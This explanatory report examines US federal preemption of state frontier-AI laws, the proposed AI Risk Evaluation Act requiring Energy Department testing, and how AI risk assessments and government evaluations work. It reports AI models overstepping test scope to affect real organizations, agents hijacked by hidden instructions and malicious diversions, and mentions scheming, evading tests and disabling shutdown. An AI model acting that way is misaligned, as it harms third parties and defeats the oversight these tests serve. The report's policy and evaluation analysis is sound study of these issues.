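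Some of Cruz's fellow Republicans still opposed the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to drop it, and Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on subjects such as children's safety and people's likenesses, as long as those laws did not unduly burden AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later because she thought it still left children and artists exposed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to strike the moratorium. Only Sen. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

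The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium once he had lost, and the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposes preemption, reports that he pledged to bring it back. In November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to the web edition of that report, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), but that attempt also failed.

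### The executive order of December 2025

In November, Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Washington Legal Foundation [WLF], 2026). On 11 December he signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and federal money.

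The Justice Department had to form an AI Litigation Task Force to handle the lawsuits, and did so in January 2026. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules. The best-known case concerns a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and loans. In April the department joined a suit against the law by Elon Musk's company xAI, and on 27 April a federal magistrate judge temporarily blocked Colorado from enforcing it. The state's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one in May. Because Colorado's law did not address catastrophic risk, the case is weak evidence of how the frontier laws would fare in court.

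The order's funding conditions have had less visible effect. The order directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and deny those states the money left over from a $42 billion broadband program after networks are built. It also directed other agencies to consider similar conditions on their own grants. New York still completed the RAISE Act three months after the order, and Illinois passed SB 315 with no votes against it in the House.

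Republican states also kept passing AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of the year. These laws are limited evidence that the states were defying the White House, because many of them protect children, and the White House had said it did not want Congress to preempt child safety laws.

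That promise was one of the order's exceptions. The others covered data centers and the states' own purchase and use of AI. The exceptions applied only to the legislation the White House was to recommend to Congress and did not limit the task force's lawsuits.

### The White House framework and the Blackburn draft

The White House released its recommendations to Congress in March 2026 as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it considered an interstate matter with consequences for national security. It also wanted to keep states from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. States would keep their general laws on subjects such as fraud and child protection, and their control over zoning.

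The framework also recommended that Congress not create any new federal rulemaking body for AI. Existing agencies would handle AI in their own fields, with help from industry-led standards. On frontier models, the White House mainly asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies had the technical capacity to understand them. Under this plan, Congress would have displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act without requiring developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents.

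Blackburn released a competing draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, in the same month. Like the White House, she wanted one national standard. Her draft would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and replace them with federal requirements, including a duty of care for developers, written protocols for catastrophic risk and a testing program at the Energy Department. It would also end Section 230's protection for websites and include long-standing bills on children's safety and digital replicas. Together, these provisions would impose much heavier regulation than the White House had asked for.

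The disagreement within the party extended beyond Blackburn and Cruz. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, Hayden (2026) said that the administration was defending its framework by pointing to "woke" state laws and a patchwork of policies, but he argued that state AI policies reveal what Americans want. WLF concluded in June that preempting state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise. Obernolte and Trahan have attempted one with a bill that would preempt some state law in return for federal duties.

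### How much do the state laws conflict?

The usual argument for preemption is that complying with different state laws is expensive. A company that sells the same model in every state may have to follow fifty sets of rules, and legal fees are a bigger burden for a start-up than for Google. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal law has to preempt state laws because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Adam Thierer made a related point in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, that many states are importing European-style regulation. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2025) accepted in its report on the moratorium that preemption would in principle bring consistent rules and simpler compliance.

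The number of state AI bills makes the problem look worse than it is, because most bills never become law. Thierer and Kevin Frazier titled a May 2025 article "1,000 AI Bills", but MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) counted only 26 laws with broad mandates for private companies. Most of the other AI laws enacted that year dealt with specific harms.

The frontier laws conflict even less. They share a compute threshold, a revenue test, a definition of catastrophic risk and most of their duties. A developer can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting everything to every state within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency. The Illinois audit adds a cost, but no other state forbids it. Latham & Watkins told clients that compliance programs built for California and New York should need only modest adjustments for Illinois, with no significant new spending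 for more than a year. This is fairly good evidence, since law firms earn money from complicated compliance.

The similarity is partly deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the RAISE Act harmonizes with existing rules rather than adding to a patchwork, and Dunne (2026) wrote in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the three laws form what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". KPMG (2026) suggested that such laws could become a national standard in practice. OpenAI seems content with that. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), the company had opposed similar bills but endorsed the one in Illinois as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set the rules for everyone.

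*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes SB 315 as an addition to an emerging patchwork. Engine, which represents start-ups, objects that rules for the largest models also affect the small companies that build products on those models. This could happen if developers raised prices or delayed releases to comply, but a law requiring them to publish documents they mostly publish already should cause little of either.

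The Illinois bill also has an interoperability section to avoid duplication. It lets a developer comply with the state law by following a federal one, provided that the federal rules on incidents, risks and audits are substantially equivalent. If Congress passed a law of similar strength, companies could mostly follow one set of rules in Illinois without preemption. Presumably by design, the section does not help companies that want weaker rules.

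Future state laws could conflict much more. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in New York's financial regulator can write rules under the act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. California's November proposals go further. If California and New York each set technical safety standards, a model could pass in one state and fail in the other. A California shutdown order could also cut off users in Texas, because developers train and often run their models in California. The best case for preemption rests on these possible future laws rather than on SB 53.

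### Commerce, security and the case for keeping state law

Congress clearly has the power to preempt state AI laws under its authority over interstate commerce. It is much less clear that courts would strike down the frontier laws if Congress did nothing. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court held that effects outside a state are not enough on their own to invalidate its law. The frontier laws apply equally to local and out-of-state developers, so a challenge on these grounds would be difficult, although a state order that halted a model nationwide might be more vulnerable.

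National security is a better reason for federal action. Federal agencies have classified intelligence, secure computers and experts on nuclear and biological weapons. A state emergency office can't easily judge whether a model gives useful help with nerve agents. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* relies on this expertise and on the federal government's ability to coordinate with other countries. But the argument supports federal testing more than it supports removing state law. California can require a company to publish its safety framework while CAISI tests its models for weapons risks, which is roughly how things work now.

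The main argument for keeping state law has been that Congress offered nothing to replace it. The 2025 moratorium contained no federal duties for developers, and the March framework contained almost none. If the moratorium had passed, developers would have had no binding frontier rules in any of the three states, and Congress would have had less reason to bargain. State laws give companies that want uniform rules a motive to accept federal ones. This argument is weaker against a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which would impose its own duties.

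States can also act faster and learn from the results. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says that writing rules too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting too long may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this problem by having companies disclose how they manage risk and having officials check what they say. A federal agency could later use the resulting evidence to write better rules.

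So far the states have done little to test different approaches to regulating AI. If their laws are similar enough to keep compliance costs low, comparing them will not show which approach works best. The most important difference between them is the Illinois audit, which does not start until 2028. The narrow definition of a critical safety incident also limits what officials will learn, and Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The states may still learn faster than Congress, which has produced no evidence about which approach works best.

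State law can also protect against weak federal oversight. Even a strong federal statute may go unenforced if the responsible agency's leaders do not want to enforce it, and a small office like CAISI can lose its staff or budget in a single year. State attorneys general answer to different voters and could continue to bring cases. They could do so only if Congress set a federal floor that states could exceed, as the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act propose, or at least let states enforce the federal rules. Under a federal ceiling without state enforcement, developers would face only the rules the federal government chose to enforce.

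## September 2025: the bill to require testing by the Department of Energy

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom approved SB 53 in California, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or S. 2938. The bill would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI models and would bar companies from releasing them without taking part. The department would then use the results to recommend a permanent system of oversight. Two years earlier, the same senators had wanted a licensing body immediately, but this bill would leave Congress to decide about licensing after the department had collected evidence.

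### Which models and companies the bill covers

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which would be about as hard as passing a new law. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* suggests that this mechanism is meant to keep the threshold realistic as training methods improve, but the process would probably be too slow for that.

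A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a model for commercial use. A company qualifies as soon as it takes steps to start a training run. The bill has no revenue test, so it could cover a start-up that downloaded and modified someone else's frontier model, even if it spent very little on training. The bill does not define a substantial modification.

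Each developer would have to participate in the testing program and, on request, give the Secretary the materials needed to run the program. These may include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs the model, and details of its design and training. A developer that failed in either duty could not deploy a model. Deployment includes selling access to people outside the company or publishing the weights, but not internal use.

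The bill would fine violators at least $1 million a day, whereas $1 million is the maximum in the FRONTIER Act. A year of violations would cost at least $365 million, which is 73% of annual revenue for a developer that just meets California's $500 million test, but 1% for a company with revenue of $36.5 billion. Biometric Update described the fine as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That may depend on whether the fine imposed is above the minimum, and the bill has no rules for choosing a higher figure.

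### What the department would test

The Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. Its tests would collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that covers:

- loss of control of the system
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist group or other enemy will use it as a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure, such as the power grid
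- significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets
- scheming, in which the system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do
- an attempt at any of these.

This is much broader than the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, because it sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. The bill defines loss of control especially broadly, to include any behavior contrary to a system's instructions. A chatbot that wrote 300 words when its operator had asked for 200 would qualify, as would one that disabled its own shutdown switch. A broad definition has the advantage of including near misses, which Illinois companies will often not have to report. But the department would need to rank incidents by severity so that trivial ones don't obscure serious ones.

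Effects on work would be harder to test. An evaluation can show whether a model prepares tax returns as well as an accountant does, but not how many accountants employers will keep.

The department would have to test models with attacks at least as strong as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) it expected in the real world. Its red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. Some testing would be classified, and the department would arrange independent outside assessments where feasible. It would then give each developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures. It would also recommend emergency plans and ways to contain dangerous models.

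Both sponsors presented the bill as a way to inform the public. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Josh Hawley's office, Blumenthal said the program would give people the information they need to benefit from AI and avoid its pitfalls. However, the bill requires reports only to developers and Congress. If the most worrying results came from classified tests, the public might learn little about them.

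### How one model would reach the market

Suppose the program is running when a company called Larkspur starts training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Larkspur is a covered developer as soon as training starts, but the bill does not require it to notify anyone. The process begins when Larkspur contacts the department or when the department hears about the model and requests materials.

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but criticizes it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. MIRI is a research nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, so it worries about what a model might do inside the company developing it. The gap is a little smaller than this criticism implies, since the Secretary could apparently request materials as soon as a training run was under way, but officials would first have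 to know that the project existed.

The department now requests the weights. Larkspur offers to let the testers use the model on its own servers instead. The Secretary may demand only what is "necessary to carry out the program", and Larkspur argues that the weights are not. The bill has no procedure for settling this dispute. If Larkspur refused for 60 days and a court then ruled against it, it could owe at least $60 million without having released anything. Many companies would hand over the weights rather than risk that penalty.

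It is also unclear when Larkspur has done enough to release the model, because the bill does not define participation or set a time limit for the tests. Since the program is meant to "offer" testing, Larkspur could argue that it is participating once it has enrolled and delivered the materials. The department could reply that a developer that leaves halfway through the tests has not participated. The department's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but it would let slow testing delay a release indefinitely.

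The bill's bar on deployment depends only on whether the developer has participated and provided the materials, and there is no passing score. The text therefore doesn't support two press descriptions of the bill. Nextgov said it would bar deployment until a model meets required safety criteria, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described testing and approval before release. If the tests finished and the report found that Larkspur's model could help a novice shut down a water treatment plant, Larkspur could apparently release the model the next day. The report might then be damaging evidence in a lawsuit, unless it was classified and the injured people's lawyers never saw it.

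The bill would not require Larkspur to report incidents after release. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, has cautioned that pre-deployment testing "is important, but it is not enough" and said that Congress should combine it with reports of harm from models in use. The bill also does not specify whether an updated version would need new tests.

Models already on sale present a similar problem. The bill doesn't exempt them or delay its start date, so a company selling access to one on the day of enactment would have to participate in a program that might not exist for another 90 days. The sensible reading is that the duty begins when the program opens, but the sponsors should write that into the bill.

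### The plan for permanent oversight

The second stage of the bill begins with a plan that the Secretary must send to Congress within 360 days of enactment. If the department used all 90 days to set up the program, it would have at most 270 days of testing before the plan was due. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year, and the program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

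The plan would summarize the test results, including any signs that models could copy themselves, deceive their operators or automate AI development. It would recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and a structure for regulation. It would also propose ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing automatically and continuously, which could help officials find projects like Larkspur's. If the department needed more money, or if a new agency would do the job better, the Secretary would say so in the plan.

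Read literally, the bill requires the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements even if the tests suggest that licensing is unnecessary, although the sponsors want the advice to follow from the evidence. In *S 2938 Introduced*, Coyle (2025) argued that the bill does not give the department regulatory power, but that its mandatory disclosures and fines make it "a de facto regulatory scheme". He thought active regulation was certain to follow, but that depends on how Congress responds to the plan, because any license would need another act of Congress.

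In a separate list of the program's duties, the bill would require the department to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. This definition doesn't require AI to exceed human abilities, whereas in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), from Marsha Blackburn's office, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, uses the word for systems that "drastically exceed" them. The department might therefore have to prepare its options well before AI reached the level Colson describes.

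Reason called the clause ominous, while MIRI was glad that the senators were taking superintelligence seriously. The clause only requires officials to prepare options. The bill would not allow the government to take over a company, and a president who tried to do so without an act of Congress would face the 1952 Supreme Court ruling that ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

MIRI would also like the plan to cover international agreements, because superintelligence built abroad would threaten Americans too. The bill does not mention such agreements, which limits how much safety it could provide even if every American developer complied.

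### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, has made a detailed case against giving the department model weights. Its paper *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticizes Sen. Marsha Blackburn's draft, but Title VI of that draft contains essentially the same testing program as the September 2025 bill, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Weights can represent billions of dollars of research in a file that fits on a thumb drive, and every extra copy gives thieves another target. The foundation counts 159 successful intrusions into the department's systems between 2010 and 2014. In 2020 Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts in US nuclear weapons.

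This is a serious objection. The closest the bill comes to answering it is to say that the program should be secure and the testing classified. The 2020 breach affected business networks, and the department could keep weights on better-protected classified networks. But the bill does not require the department to do this, or to delete the weights after testing. The department could avoid much of the risk by testing models on the developers' own computers. The bill allows this because it does not require the Secretary to request the weights.

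Coyle adds that nothing in the bill would stop the department from sharing what developers submit, including under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. That law already exempts trade secrets and properly classified information, so a rival probably couldn't get a model's weights through a request. His point is stronger for material the department chooses to share, because the bill sets no rules for passing it to other agencies.

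Another objection is that the bill would delay releases. Reason complained that developers would have to spend more time and money on precautions before releasing a model. It also quoted Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Officials would have no explicit veto, as Larkspur's case shows, but tests without a deadline could still block a release. The voluntary framework in Trump's June 2026 order limits early government access to 30 days. A similar limit in the bill would answer much of this objection, though the department might then have to stop testing a model before it had finished.

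Blumenthal would probably accept some delay. When he introduced the bill, he said that AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market without basic testing. The Free State Foundation's *Sanders' AI Bill Is a Red Herring and Blackburn's Has Problems* (2026) argues that start-ups would suffer most from rules like those in Blackburn's draft. The compute threshold should protect nearly all of them, at least from the testing program, except those that modify very large models.

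The bill would allow a company to release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, after participating. Testing before release is especially valuable for these models because the company can't recall the copies later. But a Chinese developer could put its weights online without participating, and the department would struggle to collect a fine. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that serving legal papers on companies based in China is especially slow, and it praises Blackburn's draft for requiring foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive such papers. S. 2938 has no such requirement, so American developers of open models could face a burden that their foreign competitors mostly avoid.

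The department might also be unable to do the work. The bill provides no new money, while the Manchin–Murkowski bill of 2024 would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for the department's AI work. Recruiting expert red teams within 90 days would be difficult even with a generous budget. The sponsors would have the Secretary recommend more funding in the plan, but the plan might not arrive until the program had been testing models for nine months.

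The foundation would rather strengthen CAISI and keep testing voluntary, which it calls "a healthy equilibrium". Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That does not quite answer the foundation, since CAISI's testers work for the government. A better answer is that voluntary testing stops working when a company withdraws, and a company with a dangerous model may have the most reason to withdraw.

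Supporters also point to the industry's predictions. In MacKenzie's statement, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that Congress should get serious about oversight if developers are right that AI could surpass human intelligence. Someone who doubts these predictions could still support the bill, because testing would help show whether they are accurate.

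### Where the bill stands

The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action since then and only two cosponsors, Blumenthal and Blackburn. Blackburn joined in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) says that her position as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered, but that industry opposition could still stop it. Hawley does not sit on the committee, and its chairman is Cruz, who led the campaign to override state AI laws.

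The sponsors tried again in September 2026 with a letter asking for a vote, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about the dangers of their companies' products. The letter cited recent cases of rogue AI agents hacking into public websites. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election.

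Hawley told Roll Call that month that the administration was already doing some of this testing "informally", which he welcomed. He wanted to "put a little more process around it" to assure people that it would continue. His bill goes further than this description suggests. The administration's arrangement is voluntary, while S. 2938 would let officials demand a company's weights, and a company that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

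He was more forceful at a hearing on 30 September, where he called for new AI regulation and promoted a forthcoming bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

A week later, Sen. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles for AI legislation, which include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). S. 2938 will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If Hawley and Blumenthal reintroduce it, it will probably go back to the same committee.

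## What a federal risk assessment measures, and how far it can be trusted

Hawley and Blumenthal want the Energy Department to collect data on how likely a model is to cause harm, but no test measures that likelihood directly. Testers can count how often a model breaks into a practice network, but they have to estimate how many criminals will try to use it next year. A risk assessment combines measurements with estimates, so it is only as reliable as the less reliable of the two.

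### One threat from start to finish

Assessors usually state how harm could occur, draw out the model's full ability, compare it with a threshold, test the safeguards, judge the remaining risk and monitor the model after release. The example below is again Larkspur, the invented company whose model might help a novice shut down a water treatment plant. Its figures are also invented.

Officials first write down the path from the model to the harm, a description testers call a threat model. Here an extortionist picks a utility, breaks into its office network, gets from there to the computers that run the pumps, and stops the pumps long enough that a city loses clean water. Writing this out shows where the extortionist would need help. A stolen password may be enough to get into the office network, but few criminals understand pump controls, so the tests should concentrate on pump controls.

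The list of threats also limits the rest of the assessment, because testers rarely look for a danger that isn't on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concentrates on models that act against their developer's intentions, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, and none of these categories covers extortion at a water plant.

Testers then try to find the most the model can do, which they call elicitation. They turn off the safeguards, give the model hacking tools and let it make many attempts on a replica of the plant's network. They turn the safeguards off because a model that refuses to help can look just like one that doesn't know how, and a criminal may find a way around the refusal. The result is still only a minimum, since the same model might do better with more time or better tools.

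Eliciting a model's capabilities can itself cause harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default in these tests. A federal program that tested every frontier model would need to be at least as careful.

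A score means little until officials compare it with a threshold they chose in advance. For the water plant, they could measure how much the model helps novices. Suppose none of 40 novices reaches the replica's pump controls with a search engine alone, but 14 of another 40 (35%) do with the model. If officials had set the threshold at 20%, the model would have crossed it.

Trials with volunteers are slow and expensive, so developers often give the model a set of tasks to do by itself. These tests are cheaper, but a good enough model completes nearly all the tasks, and the test then can't measure how far the model's ability exceeds what the hardest task requires. This has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, according to a blog post about the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

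Crossing the threshold doesn't settle whether Larkspur's product is dangerous, because customers get the model with its safeguards on. Larkspur has trained the model to refuse such requests and runs classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and replies. A red team now attacks these defenses, and the result depends heavily on how good the attackers are. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published a test in which it tried to take control of agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by hiding instructions in material the agents read. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. After a red team wrote new attacks aimed at that model, the best one worked 81% of the time.

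Officials can now estimate how much risk is left:

attacks per year ≈ people who try × share who get past the safeguards × share who then succeed

If 200 extortionists a year tried to use the model, 5% got past its safeguards, and 35% of those succeeded, the model would add about 3.5 attacks a year. If better safeguards let only 0.5% through, it would add 0.35 a year, or about one every three years. The two percentages come from the red team and the volunteers. The 200 is someone's judgment of how many criminals would try, and if the real number is 20 or 2,000, the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

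The work continues after release, when customers connect the model to new tools and people publish new jailbreaks. Monitoring can also reveal that a safeguard was not working. The same blog post reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and then raised its past risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Testers attacking the classifiers in a laboratory could easily have missed it.

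### What the government tests now

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology in November 2023, days after the president's executive order on AI. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The new name reflected a change in policy. Lutnick wanted the office to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to evaluate foreign models as well as American ones, and to resist burdensome regulation by other governments.

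The voluntary testing continued under the new name. CAISI works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI has no power to demand a model or stop a release.

In December 2024, before the renaming, the office and its British counterpart published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release for skills in hacking, biology and software development. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, while the best comparison model solved 35%. It also solved three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models solved. These results are useful, but the difference between the two scores is only four challenges. With only 40 challenges in the test, chance alone could plausibly move a score by 15 percentage points in either direction.

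In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It did not need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the models' weights. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Lutnick presented the results as proof of American superiority, which is a reason to read them with some care. But the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for the choice of benchmarks to explain.

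Neither evaluation went through all the steps in the Larkspur example. The o1 tests mostly measured ability, and the DeepSeek tests measured ability and resistance to attack. The government did not estimate how many attacks either model would cause or decide whether that number was acceptable.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's June order added a separate channel for models with advanced hacking skills. The immediate cause was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company showed in April. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model could detect complicated software flaws and develop ways to exploit them, and that Anthropic said it had already found thousands.

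The administration reportedly considered making reviews mandatory, and some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day because he thought the order might get in the way of the American lead over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The May draft had already made reviews voluntary. The clearest change in the final version was a cut in the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30, as Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) explains.

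The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had until 1 August to set up the tests and the framework for early access. CAISI's parent institute has only a consulting role, although CAISI has more experience testing new models with their developers. The order covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, such as the operators of power grids or hospitals, who can use it to find flaws in their own systems. The public release may come much later than the phrase "pre-release review" in press accounts might suggest, so a company could change the model or its safeguards after the government had finished testing.

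The order sets no penalty or delay for a developer that declines. The developer also chooses whether to ask if an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model." A company that never asked could release a model with very strong hacking skills before the NSA had measured it. Hawley told Roll Call that he supported the order but would make this kind of reporting and monitoring mandatory.

### How many trials are enough?

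Suppose testers attack Larkspur's safeguards 300 times and never get through. The true failure rate could still be above zero, since a rare failure might not turn up in 300 attempts. If the chance of failure on each attempt is p, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

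p ≈ 3/n

After 300 attempts without a failure, the testers can say only that the safeguards probably fail less than 1% of the time. If all 43 runs of the British test had gone well, that upper limit would have been about 7%.

The volunteers' results have the same problem. None of the 40 with a search engine reached the pumps, but their true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, 200 extortionists would carry out about 14 successful attacks a year without the model's help, so officials would not know very precisely how much the model had added.

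Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. A large company could afford that many trials if they were short questions graded automatically. But if each trial were an agent's attempt at a long task and cost $50 in computing, 3 million of them would cost $150 million. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handled a billion requests a day would have about a thousand failures a day.

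The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use, and misuse violates both conditions. Testers learn much less from three million rewordings of one request than from three million different requests. Criminals keep trying until a request works, rather than choosing requests at random, and they can then repeat it or post it online. A safeguard that fails on average once in a thousand random attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once if someone tries a thousand times.

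An average failure rate across hundreds of millions of transcripts is a poor guide to the few situations in which a model is likely to misbehave. After its models got into real companies' systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found four such intrusions, or about one per 120 million. All four happened in tests from the same outside partner, where a mistake had left the models connected to the internet, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. In the British test, where testers had left the connection on deliberately, the model overstepped in about one run in five.

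Testers can partly support a claim that failures are very rare by checking several defenses separately. If the model's refusals and a classifier each fail once in a thousand attempts, and fail independently, both will fail together once in a million, and about 6,000 trials would be enough to support that claim. But a cleverly disguised request may fool both, in which case their failures aren't independent. A red team that looks for such shared weaknesses will probably learn more than one that runs more trials.

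Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, a possibility that Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

For now, developers write the most detailed risk assessments themselves, and outsiders check some of them. The nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) considers the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"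 and were not confident that its methods would have revealed the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they had little means of finding evidence the company had missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither.

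Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also become less reassuring as the models improve. METR's opinion on automated AI research has already shifted back and forth. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. In November, with much more access, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

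Nobody can say for certain whether a model has crossed a threshold for research, because the threshold has to describe something like how much faster a company's work is going because of AI, and there is no test for that. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

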